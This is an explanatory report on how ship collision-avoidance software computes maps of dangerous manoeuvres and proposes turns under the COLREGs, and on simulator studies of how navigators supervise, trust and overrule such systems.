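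For a stand-on ship, the better default when the operator doesn't answer changes during the encounter. At first, Rule 17 requires the ship to hold its course, and it does so if the software waits for an answer. The Delft automatic mode ignores the rules, so it may turn the ship as soon as it predicts a conflict. Huang's thesis includes a second mode that avoids port turns, but Huang acknowledges that this simple rule suits a give-way ship and not a stand-on one. Later, if the give-way ship has failed to act, the stand-on ship must manoeuvre, and waiting for consent becomes more dangerous than acting without it.

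A system could therefore ask for consent early and act by itself later. This would require a deadline, which one of the prototype's measures might help to set. The measure tracks how much room for manoeuvre the ship has left, and reaches 1 when the software can find no safe manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues suggest that operators can delay the proposed manoeuvre until then. That is too late for a deadline, because the ships can by then avoid a collision only by cooperating, and Rule 8 calls for action in ample time.

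If the system treats silence as approval, an investigator cannot tell from the voyage record whether the officer judged the port turn acceptable or never looked at it. Requiring a response creates a record of one, although the officer could press the button without checking anything.

A system that asks for the operator's consent may still give them no way to replace the manoeuvre. When Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs, but they would have had to take over the ship to do it. Three of the four also said they would prefer to select the alternative shown for comparison themselves. Four people are too few to establish a general preference, but their answers are consistent with the case for letting operators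 enter their own manoeuvre.

### What each check can miss

The operator can check the system's manoeuvre against the rules, the view from the window and what they have heard on the radio. The map helps them see at once that a proposal is a port turn, and whether a starboard turn is available. But the operator cannot tell from the map when it is missing a red region for a yacht too small for the radar to detect, or when it shows a ship's region in the wrong place because the software has the ship's course wrong.

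The software checks the operator's manoeuvre only for a predicted collision, which it defines as coming within the safety distance. Huang and colleagues set this distance at 0.2 miles in the Delft simulations, about four lengths of their 88-metre ship. With the same setting, the software would raise no alarm about the present course in the invented encounter, because the ships would pass 0.35 miles apart. At 12 knots, it would warn only about headings between roughly 3 and 11 degrees to port. An operator who takes the absence of an alarm as approval may therefore pass much closer than good seamanship allows.

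The check is also less dependable for large manoeuvres. The software calculates the dangerous set by approximating the ship's motion from its present behaviour, and the error grows with the size of the change. Huang acknowledges that a manoeuvre too different from the present one may lead to a collision even if the map marks it as safe. The prototype reduces the error by recalculating at every step and adding a margin to the dangerous set, but Huang leaves a rigorous proof to future research. This weakness matters because, under Rule 8, alterations should be large enough for other ships to notice, so a good officer is likely to enter large turns.

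Both checks can fail together because they rely on the same predictions. Huang simulated an encounter in which one target ship gradually sped up and another turned north partway through. A map that assumed constant course and speed showed the first ship as dangerous and the second as safe, when the reverse was true. It showed the second ship as a threat only about four minutes before the collision. Until then, an operator could have entered a manoeuvre to avoid the wrong ship, and the software could have approved it. The ordinary radar figures would not have exposed the mistake, because the standard calculation of the closest point of approach also assumes constant course and speed. A map based on the ships' planned routes showed the correct threat from the start.

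## How the map of dangerous manoeuvres is calculated and what simulations show

The red regions on the Delft map come from the velocity obstacle method, which robotics researchers named in the late 1990s. The basic version needs only school geometry, and one worked example of an encounter can show how far an operator can rely on the blank parts of the map.

### The cone of dangerous velocities

A velocity is a speed in a given direction, so each choice of course and speed is one velocity. Let r be the target ship's position relative to the own ship, w the target ship's velocity, u the velocity that the own ship might choose, and R the safety distance. After a time t, the ships are |r + wt − ut| apart, and they are too close if this distance is R or less. Dividing by t gives the condition for a dangerous choice:

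|u − (w + r/t)| ≤ R/t

For a given time t, the dangerous velocities fill a disc centred on w + r/t with radius R/t. When t is small, the disc is large, and it lies far from w because the own ship would have to close the gap quickly. As t increases, the discs get smaller and closer to w. Together, they form a cone with its tip at w.

Huang also reaches the cone by a shorter route. Treat the target ship as stationary, so that the own ship moves with the relative velocity u − w. The ships come too close if this velocity points within a certain angle of the target ship, on either side:

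half-angle of the cone = arcsin(R / |r|)

Shifting the cone by w then accounts for the target ship's real motion.

At the tip of the cone, the own ship matches the target ship's course and speed, so the distance between them stays constant. Velocities near the tip lead to a collision only after a long time. Huang therefore lets the operator set a warning time, and the software treats a velocity as safe for now if the collision would happen after that time. A blank area on the map can mean either that the ships will pass clear of each other or that they would collide only after the warning time.

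### A worked encounter

In this example, the own ship steers north at 10 knots, the target ship steers southwest at 10 knots, and the safety distance is 0.2 nautical miles, as in the 2020 Delft simulation. The target ship is assumed to be 3 nautical miles away on a bearing of 022.5 degrees. With the east component first and the north component second, the target ship's position relative to the own ship is r = (1.15, 2.77) nautical miles, its velocity is w = (−7.07, −7.07) knots, and the own ship's velocity is u = (0, 10) knots.

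The relative velocity u − w is (7.07, 17.07), or about 18.5 knots in the direction 022.5 degrees, straight at the target ship. If neither ship acts, they collide in just under ten minutes. The half-angle of the cone is arcsin(0.2/3), or 3.8 degrees, so the own ship must turn the relative velocity at least that far to one side.

Because the two ships have the same speed, a turn by the own ship rotates the direction of the relative velocity by half the angle of the turn. A turn of more than about 7.6 degrees in either direction is therefore clear, as is slowing below about 7.2 knots.

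| Own ship's manoeuvre | Closest distance (miles) | Where it crosses the target ship's track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Collision |
| 7.6° to starboard | 0.20 | 0.6 miles behind the target ship |
| 7.6° to port | 0.20 | 0.45 miles ahead of it |
| Slowing to 7.2 knots | 0.20 | 0.6 miles behind it |
| 30° to starboard | 0.78 | 5.9 miles behind it |
| 30° to port | 0.78 | 1.3 miles ahead of it |

The map does not distinguish between port and starboard turns. Both 30-degree turns lie well inside blank areas and pass 0.78 miles off, but the port turn takes the own ship across the target ship's bow. Under Rule 15, a give-way ship must avoid this if it can. The software has the information to distinguish the two turns, since Huang's thesis sorts the safe velocities by whether the target ship will pass ahead of the own ship or behind it. A designer could shade the two sides differently so that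 operators would no longer have to work out which blank area leads across the target ship's bow.

An officer who enters the 30-degree starboard turn gets no alarm, because the passing distance of 0.78 miles is almost four times the safety distance. That distance is still less than the guideline Porathe quotes, which is 1 mile in restricted waters and 2 miles in the open sea. The own ship would have to turn 39 degrees to pass 1 mile off and 84 degrees to pass 2 miles off. The smallest starboard turn that the map shows as safe can therefore range from 8 degrees to more than 80, depending on the safety distance set.

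### Predicting how the ship responds

The basic cone assumes that a ship can change its velocity at once. A real ship keeps moving along its old track for a while after the rudder goes over. Huang, Chen and van Gelder (2019), in *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea*, replaced the assumption with a prediction of the ship's response. Their software builds the dangerous set in four steps:

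1. It predicts the own ship's position at each future moment if nobody changes the ordered heading and speed.
2. It estimates how far a new order would shift the ship from that position. The estimate is G(t)Δ, where Δ is the change in the order and G(t) measures how much the ship has responded by time t.
3. For each moment, it finds every Δ that would put the own ship within the safety distance of the target ship's predicted position.
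4. It joins the sets for all the moments. The result is the red region on the map.

G(t) is close to zero at first, because no order can move a heavy ship far in a few seconds. If the ship could change its velocity instantly, G(t) would equal t, and the calculation would give the basic cone again.

The prediction matters most at close range. Huang and colleagues simulated 12 head-on encounters between model-sized ships that started 5 to 16 ship lengths apart, or about a quarter to three-quarters of a nautical mile for the 88-metre ship that the model represents. They set the safety distance at one ship length, which is 1.26 metres for the models. With the basic version, the ships came closer than this in six encounters, and an encounter took up to eight successive orders. With the generalised version, they kept the safety distance in all 12 encounters, with one order each time. One of the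 basic version's failures was by less than a millimetre, but from the shortest starting distance the models came within 0.99 metres of each other.

At longer range the gain is small. In the worked encounter, the ships start more than 60 lengths apart. If the own ship held its course for a minute before turning, the smallest clear turn would increase only from 7.6 to 8.5 degrees.

The generalised version also introduces an error. Multiplying the ordered change by G(t) assumes that the ship's shift is proportional to the change, so that a turn of 20 degrees moves it twice as far sideways as a turn of 10. It also ignores that a ship makes less headway along its old course once it has turned. In the worked encounter, this approximation puts the port edge of the red region at 7.5 degrees and the starboard edge at 7.9, although the true figure is 7.6 on both sides. The difference is too small to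 matter to a navigator, but a program that looks for the smallest change would turn to port because of it. This may be why the Delft software proposed port in its own simulation, though Huang and colleagues report only that the optimisation found port best.

### How the software settles on one manoeuvre

When neither the course to the next waypoint nor the present setting is safe, the software chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

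cost = 81 × (change in speed)² + (change in heading)²

With speed in knots and heading in degrees, a 7.6-degree turn has a penalty of about 58 and a 2.8-knot reduction in speed has a penalty of about 635, so the software chooses the turn. Because the heading change is squared, the penalty is the same whether the ship turns to port or starboard.

The software has to simplify the map before it can minimise the cost, because the red region has clear areas on both sides and the standard method for minimising a quadratic cost cannot search two separate areas at once. The software finds the point on the edge of the red region closest to the present setting, adds a small margin, draws a straight line through that point and rejects everything on the red region's side of the line. The remaining area, a half-plane, is easy to search.

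In the worked encounter, if the nearest edge is on the port side, the line leaves only port turns of more than about 7.6 degrees. The software therefore discards the 30-degree starboard turn and the reduction to 7 knots, although the operator can still see both in blank areas of the map.

Raising the penalty on port turns would not produce a starboard turn at the present speed, because the line excludes all starboard turns at that speed before the penalty is applied. The operator can avoid this problem by entering a point directly on the map.

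With several ships, the lines can rule out every manoeuvre. Suppose a second target ship makes headings from 5 to 40 degrees to port dangerous. The line for the first ship requires a turn of at least 7.6 degrees to port, and the line for the second requires a heading to the right of 5 degrees to port. No heading satisfies both, so the software finds no solution, although an operator could spot in seconds that a turn of 10 degrees to starboard is clear of both ships.

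The Japanese system described in *Development of Automatic Collision Avoidance System and Quantitative Evaluation* (Nakamura and Okada, 2019) also uses a plane of courses and speeds, but it gives each manoeuvre a preference score and subtracts a graded risk from it. The preference score is highest for keeping the present course and speed, and higher for a turn to starboard than for the same turn to port. In an example crossing, the system chose to turn 18 degrees to starboard.

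Nakamura and Okada also wanted the system to avoid alarming the people on other ships. They ran 135 encounters in a simulator with 12 captains and pilots, and used the results to divide combinations of distance and bearing change into "danger", "caution" and "safety". Crossing 0.4 miles ahead of another ship fell into the caution area, while crossing 1.2 miles ahead did not. In the worked encounter, a ship making the smallest clear port turn would cross 0.45 miles ahead of the target ship. This would probably worry the target ship's officer, even though the Delft map does not mark the turn as dangerous.

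In one simulated passage through congested water, the Japanese system and a veteran captain both got a perfect score of zero, while an inexperienced officer scored −5.7. The test included only one person at each level of experience, and the developers had tuned the system to avoid the areas where ships lose points. The result is therefore better evidence that designers can build a preference for starboard into such a map than that the system is as good as a veteran captain.

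### What the Delft simulations found

In the 2020 simulations, Huang and colleagues ran the two-ship encounter with three ways of controlling the own ship. The first used an idealised ship that can control its sideways motion. The other two used a more realistic ship that has only forward thrust and a turning force and slides sideways as it turns. In one, the software tracked the ship's heading and forward speed, and in the other, its actual direction and speed of movement.

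The software proposed a port turn under all three settings, and the ship stayed clear of the target ship each time. The idealised ship followed its orders most closely. When the software tracked heading and forward speed, the realistic ship slid sideways at more than 3 knots and overshot the ordered heading. When the software tracked the ship's actual movement, the ship slid at less than 2 knots and overshot less, and Huang and colleagues recommend this setting. When they repeated the runs with the operator's starboard turn instead of the proposed port turn, the ship followed the operator's turn and again stayed clear.

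#### Several ships at once

In the last simulation, several ships steered at 10 knots for a single point 1.5 miles ahead of ship 1. Without action, they would all have met there after nine minutes. Every ship ran the software in automatic mode. The software on ship 1 selected a manoeuvre and broadcast the ship's predicted track, then the software on ship 2 selected a manoeuvre that took that track into account, and so on through the group.

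Ship 1 first slowed by 5 knots and turned to starboard, which Huang and colleagues say mainly postponed a collision with ship 4. Sixteen seconds into the run, it was again too close to the edge of the red region and turned another 13 degrees to starboard. All the ships stayed farther apart than the safety distance.

The outcome depends largely on the order in which the ships choose their manoeuvres. The others may have already cleared the path of a ship that chooses late, which gives it priority whatever the COLREGs would require of it. Conventional ships do not take turns choosing or broadcast the track they are about to follow. The simulation therefore shows that a fleet with the same software can coordinate, but not that one equipped ship can find its way through ordinary traffic.

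#### Turning back and forth

The simulated ships sometimes oscillated between two headings. Huang and colleagues trace this to the approximation in the predicted response. When the course to the waypoint appears to lie just outside the red region, the software selects it. As the ship turns, the software recalculates the region from the new motion, and the edge moves slightly. The course now lies inside the region, so the ship turns back.

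Tracking the ship's actual movement, enlarging the margin and preferring the present order all reduced the oscillation, but none stopped it completely. Huang and colleagues suggest enlarging the red region by the largest possible prediction error, but leave this to later research.

Oscillation produces the series of small alterations that Rule 8 warns against. It also weakens the software's check on the operator, because a point the operator picks just outside the red region can be inside it a few seconds later, after the ship has started to turn. Picking a point well away from the edge avoids this and produces the large turn that the rule asks for.

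#### What is missing from these tests

No navigators took part in the simulations. The researchers supplied the operator's input themselves, already knowing that the software would propose a turn to port and that starboard was the better choice. The simulations therefore do not show how many officers would notice the port turn, how long they would need to find an alternative on the map, or how often they would pick a worse one.

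The conditions also favoured the software. The target ship in the two-ship encounter kept its course and speed exactly, and the software had accurate information about how the own ship would handle. Huang and colleagues list trials with other ships, physical experiments and uncertainty about other ships' behaviour as future work. The two-ship runs also covered only one encounter, so they could not show how often the software proposes a bad manoeuvre.

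### May a give-way ship turn to port?

Huang and colleagues explain the operator's correction by saying that the give-way ship in their encounter "is not allowed to take port-side turns". The COLREGs contain no such ban. In NOAA's edition, Rule 15 limits where the give-way ship passes, not which way it turns, and Rule 17 limits port turns in a crossing only for the stand-on ship. The appendix to their 2019 paper correctly applies this limit to the stand-on ship, but omits the exception for when circumstances don't allow compliance.

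In the worked encounter, the own ship could lawfully turn 135 degrees to port, onto the same course as the target ship, and stay 3 miles from it without crossing its bow. This would be an odd choice in open water, but with a shoal to starboard, some port turn could be the best manoeuvre available. Software that bans all port turns would not propose such a turn, and an operator who believed they were always forbidden would reject it.

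Huang and colleagues still reach the right conclusion about the encounter they simulate. The proposed turn takes the own ship across the target ship's bow, and nothing in the simulation justifies it, so an officer should reject the proposal.

### How long the operator can wait

Huang and van Gelder (2019), in *Time-Varying Risk Measurement for Ship Collision Prevention*, define the prototype's measure of remaining room for manoeuvre, the time-varying collision risk, as a ratio:

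risk = reachable velocities that lead to a collision / all reachable velocities

A velocity is reachable if the ship can turn and change speed enough to attain it before the collision. As the ships approach, the cone widens and the set of reachable velocities shrinks, so the risk rises towards 1.

The measure is the share of reachable velocities that are dangerous, not the probability that the ships will collide, despite its name. Huang and van Gelder treat all reachable velocities as equally likely, as if the officer chose one at random. At a value of 0.5, half the options are dangerous, but an attentive officer would choose from the other half. Huang and van Gelder also assume that the target ship keeps its course and speed, that turning does not slow the own ship and that there is no wind or current.

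Tests of the measure used a model of a very large tanker at 10 knots. In one crossing, the tanker had many safe options about nine minutes before the collision and none 67 seconds before it. When a ship approached from astern on a collision course, the risk stayed below 0.5 for most of the encounter and then rose steeply. Adding a third ship raised the risk even if that ship would have passed safely, because it blocked some of the safe options. A later paper on an improved version, *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships*, also concludes that more ships mean more risk and that ignoring how a ship handles leads to underestimating the danger.

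Huang and colleagues suggest postponing the manoeuvre until the risk reaches 1, and the worked encounter shows what this would involve. For simplicity, suppose the own ship keeps its speed and can turn instantly by up to 90 degrees either way.

| Minutes after the start | Distance apart (miles) | Smallest clear turn | Share of turns that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8° | 8% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 16° | 17% |
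| 7 | 0.84 | 27° | 30% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 44° | 49% |
| 8.8 | 0.28 | 90° | 100% |

Half the turns are still available after eight minutes, but all of them are ruled out within the next minute. By then the ships are about 520 metres apart and 55 seconds from collision. A real ship takes time to turn, so it would have to start turning earlier than the table shows.

Waiting this long conflicts with Rules 8 and 16 and makes the map less reliable. Well before the eighth minute, the target ship's officer will probably have noticed that the own ship is not giving way. Rule 17 then permits the target ship to manoeuvre, and later requires it to. Once it does, the red region is in the wrong place, so an operator who waits for the last safe manoeuvre is relying on the target ship to hold its course.

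The measure would be more useful with a larger safety distance. If the distance were 1 mile instead of 0.2, the own ship in the example would have no safe turn of up to 90 degrees left after about five minutes, while the ships were still 1.4 miles apart. A system could sound an alarm some time before then. The 0.2-mile setting could serve as a separate alarm for emergencies, when any manoeuvre that prevents contact is worth taking.

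The mistaken ban on port turns also affects the risk measure. Huang and van Gelder removed all port turns from one crossing to make the tanker comply with the COLREGs, and the risk rose slightly because most of those turns were safe. They conclude that a ship that follows the rules has to act earlier to keep the risk the same. That is sensible advice, but part of the increase comes from removing port turns that the rules allow.

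### When the target ship does not hold its course

All the blank areas in the worked encounter depend on the target ship continuing southwest at 10 knots. If the target instead turns 30 degrees to starboard just as the own ship turns, the own ship's dangerous headings shift from those within 7.6 degrees of its present course to those between about 22 and 38 degrees to port. The 30-degree port turn, which the map showed as clear, now leads to a collision. The 30-degree starboard turn becomes safer, and the ships pass 1.5 miles apart.

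If the target ship instead turns 30 degrees to port, the own ship's port turn becomes the safer one and its starboard turn leads to a collision. But the own ship is on the target ship's port side, and under Rule 17 a stand-on ship in that position should not turn to port. The officer's starboard turn is therefore dangerous only if the target ship turns to port against the rules, while the software's port turn is dangerous if the target ship turns to starboard, as everyone would expect under the rules. The two turns look equally good on a map that holds the target ship's course fixed.

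Huang's thesis describes a way to include such possibilities, called the probabilistic velocity obstacle. This method assigns a probability to each of several tracks that the target ship might follow and calculates the set of dangerous velocities for each track. The probability that a velocity leads to a collision is the sum of the probabilities of the tracks for which it is dangerous.

Suppose that an officer gives the target ship a 70% chance of holding its course, a 25% chance of turning 30 degrees to starboard and a 5% chance of turning 30 degrees to port. The chance of a collision is then 70% if the own ship does nothing, 25% if it turns 30 degrees to port and 5% if it turns 30 degrees to starboard. These probabilities are invented, but almost any that assume the target ship usually obeys the rules would favour a turn to starboard. A display with several shades of red could show the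 difference without coding Rule 15. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk the map may leave unmarked, because marking every velocity with any chance of a collision would leave few areas blank.

Li, Mou and colleagues added the COLREGs and good seamanship to the risk measure in *A rule-aware time-varying conflict risk measure for MASS considering maritime practice* (2021). In *Towards real-time ship collision risk analysis* (2022), they used past AIS tracks to estimate how likely a target ship is to follow different tracks. They sorted the past tracks into common routes and measured how ships speed up, slow down and drift sideways along each one. They used these measurements to generate a sample of possible tracks for the target ship. For each possible track, they simulated the own ship's available turns and engine orders and calculated the share that would bring the two ships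 too close. The risk is the average of these shares, weighted by the probability of each track.

In tests on real traffic data from the approaches to Ningbo-Zhoushan, one of the world's busiest ports, the method's reported results were closer to the actual situation than those of the earlier measure. The method also handles several target ships, but it has to consider every combination of their possible tracks. With ten tracks for each of three ships, it must evaluate a thousand cases at every update.

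Two of the method's assumptions limit what it could add to an operator's map. For a crossing, it counts only starboard turns of up to 90 degrees as available, which excludes port turns even when they are lawful and safe. It also assumes that the target ship follows its usual route, so it can show that the ship might be somewhat faster, slower or further to one side than expected, but not that its officer might turn 30 degrees to avoid a collision. The sample therefore lacks the tracks that would matter most in the worked encounter. To include them, developers would need to use data from encounters in which ships gave way or failed to, as well as from the routes ships follow when nothing is in their way.

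## Simulator experiments on when navigators intervene

Researchers in Norway tested whether navigators catch a bad proposal, which the Delft simulations could not show because no navigators took part. They used a full-mission simulator, a replica of a ship's bridge with working instruments and a simulated view through the windows. Seven navigators each supervised an autonomously steered ship in the same eight scenarios, in random order, for a total of 56 runs. In each run, the system announced what it planned to do, and the navigator had one to two minutes to decide whether to allow it.

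### The 56-run experiment

The researchers based the scenarios on challenging encounters from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway. In several of these encounters, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. The own ship was an 80-metre container ship with good manoeuvrability, sailing in a part of the fjord three to four miles wide where coastal ferries cross every half hour.

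Each run began when the system detected a possible conflict. The navigator then entered the bridge without having followed the traffic. An electronic chart showed the planned route and, as a dotted red line, the proposed deviation from it. The autopilot would start following the red line at the announced time unless the navigator took manual control. The chart did not show why the system proposed the deviation or what other manoeuvres were safe, so a navigator who disliked the proposal had to work out an alternative from the radar, the chart and the view outside.

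In the first scenario, the own ship had to give way to a northbound ferry on its starboard side, while a ship to port had to give way to the own ship. The red line passed behind the ferry, as Rule 15 advises, so the correct response was not to intervene. In some other scenarios, the system detected a conflict but proposed keeping the present course and speed, which can be right for a stand-on ship.

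The researchers prepared these proposals in advance, without using a planner, and made some of them poor on purpose. Three experts independently judged whether each scenario called for an intervention. The method excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree. This gives a clear answer to score against, but it removes the encounters in which competent navigators would choose differently from one another, where an operator's judgement might matter most.

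### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Each run can end in one of four ways. A true positive (TP) is a necessary intervention made in time, and a false negative (FN) is a necessary intervention that came too late or not at all. A false positive (FP) is a needless intervention, and a true negative (TN) is a good proposal that the navigator left alone. Three measures summarise the counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

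specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all runs

Sensitivity is the share of bad proposals navigators stop, and specificity is the share of good proposals they let through. A navigator who always intervenes has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so either number is hard to interpret without the other.

| | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
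| Navigator 1 | 7 of 8 | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Navigator 4 | 2 of 8 | At most 50% | At least 75% | 50% to 75% |
| Scenario 5 (no intervention needed) | 5 of 7 | – | 2/7 = 29% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Scenario 8 (intervention needed) | 7 of 7 | 7/7 = 100% | – | 7/7 = 100% |

Navigator 1 stopped every bad proposal but also three of the four good ones. Navigator 4 let at least two bad proposals through but may still have had higher accuracy than Navigator 1, because a missed danger and a needless intervention lower accuracy equally. Navigator 7 had the highest accuracy, with high sensitivity and high specificity.

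Over the 56 runs, true positives equalled true negatives and false positives equalled false negatives, so all three measures were the same. It also follows that 28 runs called for an intervention and that four of the eight proposals were faulty. Navigator 1 and scenario 5 together account for at least seven needless interventions, so the three measures can be at most 75% (21 out of 28). Either accepting or rejecting every proposal would have been right in half the runs.

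The navigators did well in simple encounters, where they could infer the system's reasoning from its route. With one ship crossing from starboard, a starboard turn shows that the system has detected the ship and identified its own ship as the one that must give way. In more complex traffic, a route could have several explanations, and the navigators tended to take over when they could not explain it.

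### Needless interventions that created danger

In scenario 5, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship, although Rule 15 made the ferry the stand-on ship. Five of the seven navigators intervened when the experts saw no need to. Two of these interventions led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships come dangerously near each other. In interviews afterwards, the researchers found that the navigators had not noticed the close-quarters situation and believed they had understood the traffic and acted properly.

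These two cases matter more than the count of needless interventions because the navigators replaced a good proposal with a worse manoeuvre. The simulator did not check the replacement manoeuvres. The Delft software would have compared them with its dangerous set, but it might still have accepted them if it had predicted that the ferry would hold its course.

As the earlier formula showed, an operator improves on the system alone only by correcting more bad proposals than they spoil good ones. If every needless intervention counts as spoiling a good proposal, and sensitivity equals specificity, the operator must be more accurate than the system to help. Navigators with 75% accuracy would improve the results of a system that is right half the time, but worsen those of a system that is right 95% of the time.

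That calculation is too harsh on the navigators, since many needless interventions do no harm. If only the two close-quarters situations count as harm, the navigators spoiled 2 of 28 good proposals, or about 7%. If they also corrected 75% of the faulty ones, they would improve on any system that was wrong more than about 9% of the time. However, two incidents are far too few to establish a rate, and the researchers chose difficult encounters.

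### Agreeing with the turn but not with the wait

Several navigators who intervened needlessly said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They did not object to the turn itself, but the autopilot would not start it until the announced time. Rule 16 requires a give-way ship to act early, so their impatience was reasonable. The scoring nevertheless does not distinguish them from navigators who thought the route was wrong.

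The researchers suggest that a system should carry out a manoeuvre promptly once the operator has approved it. With an "approve now" control, the navigator could start the turn at once and leave the steering to the autopilot. This would avoid an unnecessary switch to manual control, during which the navigator might steer a different manoeuvre from the one they had just judged acceptable. It would also help researchers in later experiments distinguish navigators who disagreed with a proposal from those who only disliked the delay.

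A button that ends the wait also makes it easier to approve a manoeuvre without checking it. Many navigators in the experiment intervened soon after the alert, the fastest after 15 seconds, which is very little time to compare a route with the movements of three or four ships. A system could record how long each operator took to approve, and an investigator could then tell which operators had barely checked the manoeuvre.

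### What the participants thought of the system

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) probably describes the same runs. It also reports seven participants, eight scenarios based on real traffic in a fjord in western Norway, and a proposed route drawn as a dotted red line on an electronic chart. Four of the eight proposals were faulty, the same number implied by the 56-run results. Neither account states the overlap outright, but treating them as two independent experiments could count the same people twice.

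Madsen and colleagues describe the participants as final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea. The students did not know that the system was a mock-up. They imagined themselves in charge of eight ships from a control room ashore, and went to a ship's bridge when its system raised a red flag. After the eight scenarios, they marked their opinions on scales, and the researchers converted the marks to percentages.

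| Question | Mean rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate was the system? | 60% | 20–88% |
| How reliable was it? | 61% | 19–98% |
| How trustworthy was it? | 58% | 32–71% |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44% | 16–75% |
| How easily did you understand how it reached its suggestions? | 59% | 21–78% |

Some of these ratings are high for a system that was wrong half the time. When asked, two participants said no suggestion had seemed misleading. Madsen and colleagues say that none of the faulty routes would have caused a collision, which may explain why some participants did not object to them. But the account of the 56 runs describes some of the faulty proposals as dangerous.

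In the 56-run results, navigators who said they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly more accurate, nor did they intervene less often. With only seven participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If both accounts number the participants in the same order, the navigator who intervened seven times rated their understanding at 74%, and the one who intervened twice rated it at 72%. Navigators' confidence that they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

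One scenario shows how a navigator could intervene correctly for the wrong reason. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the participants thought the system's route turned to port and passed ahead of both. In fact, the route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The proposal was still one of the faulty ones, so stopping it because of this misreading would have counted as a true positive. Five of the seven participants said suggestions were much harder to understand when the system had to consider more than one ship.

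All seven asked for a way to fast-forward the encounter and see how the proposed manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied, three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several manoeuvres in order of priority. These features may not help everyone equally. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and van de Merwe found uneven gains in situation awareness and a tendency toward passive decisions.

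### How well the results would carry over to sea

Seven people are too few to estimate any rate precisely. If five of seven navigators intervene in a scenario, the true share among similar navigators could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Each person also judged only four good and four faulty proposals, so a single different decision changes that person's sensitivity or specificity by 25 percentage points. The large differences between navigators are a more dependable finding than any average.

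The participants' inexperience could have affected the results in either direction. Officers who know the fjord might have expected the ferry to make room for the cruise ship and left the system alone. Or they might have overruled it more often because of their own firm habits. The participants were used to simulators but new to supervising this system. The researchers accept that practice could change the results.

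A real planner tends to repeat its errors, so an operator can learn to watch for them. After a few weeks with the Delft prototype, for example, an officer might check every port turn more carefully. The prepared routes gave participants less chance to learn such a pattern. They also did not test failures to detect a ship, which may be harder to catch. The researchers propose testing this by leaving ships out of the system's picture and comparing navigators who can see which ships it has considered with navigators who cannot.

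The simulator experiments probably differ most from service at sea in their share of faulty proposals. If one proposal in a hundred were faulty instead of one in two, navigators would probably intervene less often, which would raise specificity but lower sensitivity. If both stayed at 75%, a thousand proposals would lead to 7 or 8 necessary interventions and nearly 250 needless ones. No operator would keep working that way for long, so the measured rates cannot simply be applied to a better system.

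### How trust changes during an encounter

The researchers suspected that some navigators intervened quickly because they mistrusted the system, while others relied on it too much. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, studied how trust changes as an encounter develops. Their 26 participants included captains, pilots and deck officers, and half had more than eight years of experience. They all watched a simulated encounter in which a 225-metre bulk carrier had to give way to a container ship coming from starboard. The researchers presented the bulk carrier as autonomous, but an experienced operator steered it from a script.

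Each participant saw four versions of the encounter. The bulk carrier turned to starboard at the usual time, to port at the usual time, to starboard early, or to starboard at the last feasible moment. It avoided a collision in all four. After each version, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the ship at five stages: at the start, during routine navigation, while it was deciding how to avoid the other ship, during the manoeuvre and at the end.

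Song and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, which separates influences that all participants share from each person's own general level of trust:

rating = shared effects of stage, manoeuvre and background + personal level + unexplained remainder

The shared effects of the manoeuvre, the stage and the participants' recorded backgrounds explained 34% of the variation in the ratings. Adding personal levels raised this to 77%, so lasting differences between people accounted for about 43%, more than all the shared effects combined. Navigators' behaviour in the 56 runs differed in a similar way, with one intervening almost every time and another hardly at all.

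Trust rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship began to select and carry out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. The fall, which Song and colleagues call sharp, was statistically detectable but no more than a third of a point on the scale. The average ratings for the five stages all lay between 3.62 and 3.94.

The direction of the turn had a clearer effect. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). Song and colleagues also report lower trust after early and last-moment turns, but the significance test they discuss compares port with starboard, so the evidence on timing is weaker. If early turns do reduce trust, starting every approved manoeuvre as soon as possible would not suit every operator, so it would be better to let operators choose when to start.

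Participants rated all five stages after the encounter ended. Someone who had just watched the ship turn the wrong way may have remembered trusting it less from the start. The model results are consistent with this, since they showed no sign that the pattern across the five stages differed between the four versions (p = 0.725). Some of the background findings also rest on very few people. Trust reportedly fell more steeply among participants under 30, but the youngest participant was 29, so everyone in that group was 29.

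Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through conditional probabilities. Each trust rating depends on the one before it, and the direction and timing of the turn enter at the decision stage. When the system turns to port, the network gives a 33% chance of low trust during the manoeuvre. The chance of high trust is highest, at 28%, when the system turns to starboard at the usual time. The system's perceived competence had the strongest influence on trust at the end. The network combines the same participants' answers with some probabilities that the researchers chose themselves, so it does not independently confirm the experiment's results.

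The participants could not intervene, so their ratings do not show who would have stopped the port turn. Nothing in the encounter they watched justified that turn, so an experiment on whether low trust leads to mistakes would also need a port turn that a shoal or a third ship made necessary. An operator whose trust fell only because the turn went to port might reject the only good manoeuvre available.

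### How long it takes to judge and take over

The 56-run experiment gave every navigator roughly the same amount of time, one to two minutes. The researchers chose this window as a compromise, because an earlier alert would rely on a longer traffic forecast and so produce more false alarms and missed conflicts. They did not test whether more time would have improved the decisions.

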